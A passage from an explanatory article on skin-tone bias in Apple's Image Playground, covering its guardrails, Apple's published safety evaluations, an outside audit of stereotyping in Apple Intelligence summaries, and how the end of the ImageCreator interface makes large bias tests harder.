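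One MacRumors reader asked whether Apple hadn't once ruled out photorealism to prevent manipulative fakes. Apple now relies partly on labelling instead. It announced that every generated image would carry SynthID, Google's hidden watermark for AI-made pictures. It also recommends realistic images only for people aged 18 or over. The watermark seems to have arrived after the app, since *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (Chawake, 2026) described it in late October as an addition in iOS 27.2. Neither the watermark nor the age recommendation affects skin tone, and the watermark can't show whether the software lightened someone's face.

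AppleInsider's November 2026 review, *Image Playground is finally decent, and it's about time*, called the app worth using because its images had improved and users could edit them by describing changes in plain language. Any remaining bias will affect more people if more people use the app.

### Could the safeguards have stopped a skin-tone shift?

The drawn styles reduce the risk of fakes, but they don't stop the model from generating the wrong skin colour, and Gietema's results came from an app that offered only drawn styles. In iOS 27, Animation, Illustration and Sketch are still available, but users can choose "Any Style" instead and describe what they want. A photorealistic picture has more shades available, so it might match a person's skin more closely, but people are more likely to believe a lightened face if it looks like a photograph.

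Limits on depicting real people protect them from impersonation and harassment, but don't affect how dark the app draws their skin. Axios noted that Apple let users depict people they knew, including children, whereas other companies had blocked images of specific people, especially children. The 2026 version lets users put up to three people from their photo library in one picture.

The app also refused some words. The first edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's 2024 technical report, describes guardrail models, which are separate programs that check a request before the main model runs and check the result afterwards. It is not surprising that the app accepted the poverty words in Gietema's test, because "poor" is an ordinary word and a cartoon of a brown-skinned man in a worn coat is an ordinary picture. The harm appears only when someone compares that picture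 with the lighter-skinned version of the same man that the app drew for "affluent", which a program that checks one request and one picture at a time cannot do.

Blocking more words wouldn't stop prompts from changing a person's skin tone. Apple would have had to refuse "basketball" and "rap" as well as "poor", and words about wealth would still have lightened the skin. A better check would compare the skin tone in the generated picture with that in the source photo and reject the picture if they differed too much. Uneven lighting in photos would cause some false rejections, so Apple would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Apple's published accounts of its guardrails don't describe such a check. In June 2026 the company said it now uses guardrail models designed for specific languages, which should help with slurs and local taboos but not with harmless words that change someone's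 face.

Tight framing could reduce bias only in a person's surroundings, such as the shabby house that DALL·E drew for an African man. The 2026 version no longer depends on tight framing, so stereotyped surroundings are now possible too. In Apple's developer talk *Create high-quality images using Image Playground*, an engineer presents scenes with several people and wide images for banners.

The Appearance option, with its palette of skin tones, was the only safeguard that dealt with skin tone directly. But it applied only to generic people, so it could not have helped Gietema, who started from a photo of himself.

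Apple's guide to the 2026 Mac version mentions no Appearance option. According to the developer talk, users can include someone from their photo library or "simply describe an appearance using text". If a user types "a wealthy man at his desk" without specifying skin tone, the model determines it. Maurya and colleagues tested other companies' generators in much the same way and found that they produced darker faces for low-income people. The 2026 app may therefore protect less against stereotypes than the 2024 app did when generating generic people.

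### What Apple has published about its own tests

Apple's 2024 technical report describes a safety taxonomy with 12 main categories and 51 subcategories of harm, including "Hate Speech, Stereotypes, and Slurs" and "Discrimination, Marginalization, and Exclusion". Apple uses it to write a separate policy for each AI feature. Apple says features that act as tools can be more permissive, while those that may produce content beyond what the user asked for may need tighter limits. A user who types "poor" has not asked for darker skin, so by Apple's reasoning Image Playground should have tighter limits.

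The safety results in that report cover only language models. Human graders found violations in 7.5% of the on-device model's answers and 6.3% of the server model's answers to more than a thousand prompts designed to provoke harmful or false output. Even if Apple had run the same kind of test on its image generator, it might have missed the effect Gietema reported, because "affluent" and "skiing" are not provocative prompts and no single image made from them would look like a violation.

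Apple says in the 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* that it assessed the models and each feature that uses them before release. Apple may well have tested Image Playground for bias internally, but outsiders cannot judge a test without seeing its prompts and results.

Apple's June 2026 overview covers its new image model, ADM 3 Cloud. Apple describes it as a base model for creating and editing images, with adapters for specialised jobs such as personalisation in Image Playground. The training data includes public, licensed and synthetic material, but Apple gives no breakdown of the people in the pictures.

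The evaluations in the overview cover text, speech and the ability to interpret images, but not bias in the images the model creates. Apple reports that human graders scored its new synthetic voice 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87, but gives no comparable figure for how well the image model preserves a face or its skin tone. It shows sample images with a caption about diverse subjects and complex lighting, but Apple chose them, so they are weak evidence of typical results. Apple also wrote that its latest models "show significant progress" towards its responsible-AI goals, but gave no measurement. It promised more evaluations in a technical report later that summer.

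The overview, Apple's main public account of the replacement model, came out sixteen months after the press covered Gietema's test. It does not mention the test or skin tone, or explain what had gone wrong or whether Apple had fixed anything. Apple may have replied to Gietema elsewhere.

Apple's staff know how to measure stereotypes. In *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a publicly available language model complete sentences about the jobs of people from different groups and write stories about people in different jobs. Human annotators reviewed more than 10,000 completions and found bias involving several minority groups, especially in relation to gender and sexuality. The model appeared to amplify society's biases as well as reflect them. It could also stress diversity so much that it neglected everything else about a person,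 which resembles Google's error with Gemini's historical pictures.

Gietema's post cites another Apple paper, on gender bias, which also concerns language models. Apple could adapt this research to Image Playground fairly easily by using the same source photos with many different jobs and having raters compare the skin tones.

### What a large outside test can find

In February 2026, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates AI systems, published *On-Device Foundational Biases*, a large test of Apple Intelligence's automatic summaries of notifications and messages. A language model writes these summaries, so the audit provides no direct evidence about Image Playground. It does show that outsiders can learn much more from thousands of outputs than from a few pictures.

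The researchers invented 200 news stories and wrote four versions of each, changing the main character's stated ethnicity. They had Apple's model summarise every version ten times, which produced 8,000 summaries. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the share of summaries that kept the ethnicity was:

| Ethnicity in the story | Summaries that mentioned it |
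|---|---|
| White | 53% |
| Black | 64% |
| Hispanic | 86% |
| Asian | 89% |

All four groups appeared in the same stories, so differences in plot cannot explain the gaps. But the ten summaries of one version are not independent, just as repeated images from one source photo aren't. A cautious reader can treat each version of a story as a single observation, which leaves 200 per group. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is then at most about 10 percentage points. The 36-point gap between Asian and white characters far exceeds that, while the 11-point gap between Black and white characters only just exceeds it.

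Two further tests used ambiguous texts. In more than 70,000 scenarios with two people and an unclear pronoun, the model assigned the pronoun to one person's profession 77% of the time, and 67% of those assignments matched gender stereotypes. In another 900 scenarios, covering traits such as religion and disability, it invented an association 15% of the time. Of those associations, 72% followed a stereotype, so about 11% of the 900 scenarios produced a stereotyped association.

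AI Forensics ran the same 900 scenarios on Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third the size of Apple's. Gemma invented associations in 6% of them, and 59% of those matched a stereotype, so about 3.5% of scenarios produced a stereotype. Since the smaller model did better, Apple can't attribute its result simply to the limits of a model that fits on a phone.

AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases* argues that the biggest flaw in the research is that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. This is a fair criticism of the pronoun test, and AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are artificial. But it doesn't apply to the ethnicity test, in which the stories stated each person's ethnicity. That test found that the model left out the word "white" more often than the words for other groups. AppleInsider reports this as evidence that the model assumes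 people are white, which is a broader claim than what the researchers measured.

Neither outlet's coverage includes a response from Apple. Apple had responded to an earlier complaint about the same feature. In December 2024 the BBC objected to a summary that falsely said Luigi Mangione, arrested over the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Apple then disabled summaries for news apps. One screenshot was enough to prove that error, but a complaint about a pattern needs more evidence.

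Image Playground needs its own bias test because a result for one Apple model may not apply to another. Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's larger text model, which runs on Private Cloud Compute, with job applications and found no preference based on the racial associations of applicants' names. Given identical résumés under different names, the model declined to choose. When pressed, it always picked the first one listed. They warn that subtler discrimination could remain, for example through the schools or places on a résumé.

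### The end of ImageCreator

AI Forensics could run its audit because Apple lets developers' software use the on-device language model directly. For a while, Apple offered similar access for images through a tool called ImageCreator, available from iOS 18.4 according to its page in Apple's developer documentation. A developer's program could send a description, either as text or as text with images, and receive one or more generated pictures without anyone having to use the app by hand.

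iOS 18.4 came out at the end of March 2025, about six weeks after the coverage of Gietema's test, so he would have had to work by hand. ImageCreator would have suited a follow-up very well. A test with twenty people's photos and twenty images for each needs 400 images. In *Why is ImageCreator deprecated in iOS 27?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer describes a game that generated 81 images for every level, so 400 images is about five levels' worth. A program could also have saved every picture it received, which would have prevented the tester from keeping only the striking ones.

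In June 2026 Apple announced that ImageCreator would stop working in iOS 27, according to a copy of the notice in API Evangelist's *Deprecation of the ImageCreator class* (2026). The engineer in Apple's developer talk linked the decision to the move to Private Cloud Compute, which he said had meant rethinking the programming interface. Developers can now open an Image Playground panel inside their apps, where the user types a description, previews the results and accepts one. The app receives only the accepted picture. Crosley points out in *ImageCreator Is Deprecated* that apps that generated images in the background without a user have no replacement within Apple's framework.

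Large tests are therefore much harder to run on the 2026 version. At one minute per image, 400 images would take a person nearly seven hours. Apple also limits how many images people can make, with higher limits for most subscribers to its paid iCloud+ storage plans, so the work might take several days or several accounts. Testing by hand is easier in one way, because the app now automatically saves each version of a picture to its gallery. A tester who deletes nothing would have a more complete record than one who saved selected pictures in 2024.

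Moving the model to a server also makes it harder to check, because Apple could replace it without anyone updating a phone. Two people who ran the same test a month apart might unknowingly be testing different models. Dittmar and colleagues guarded against this when studying the text model by rerunning selected requests over several months and checking that the answers stayed the same. Generated images normally vary from run to run, so a tester would have to compare averages over many pictures.

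Outsiders can still run automated tests on the older on-device generator. ImageCreator stops working only in iOS 27 and later, so a device running iOS 18.4 through iOS 26 should be able to run the 400-image test. The result might not settle what happened to Gietema, because Apple could have changed the image model between December 2024 and iOS 18.4. A tester using a phone that still has iOS 18.2 would have to make the pictures by hand.
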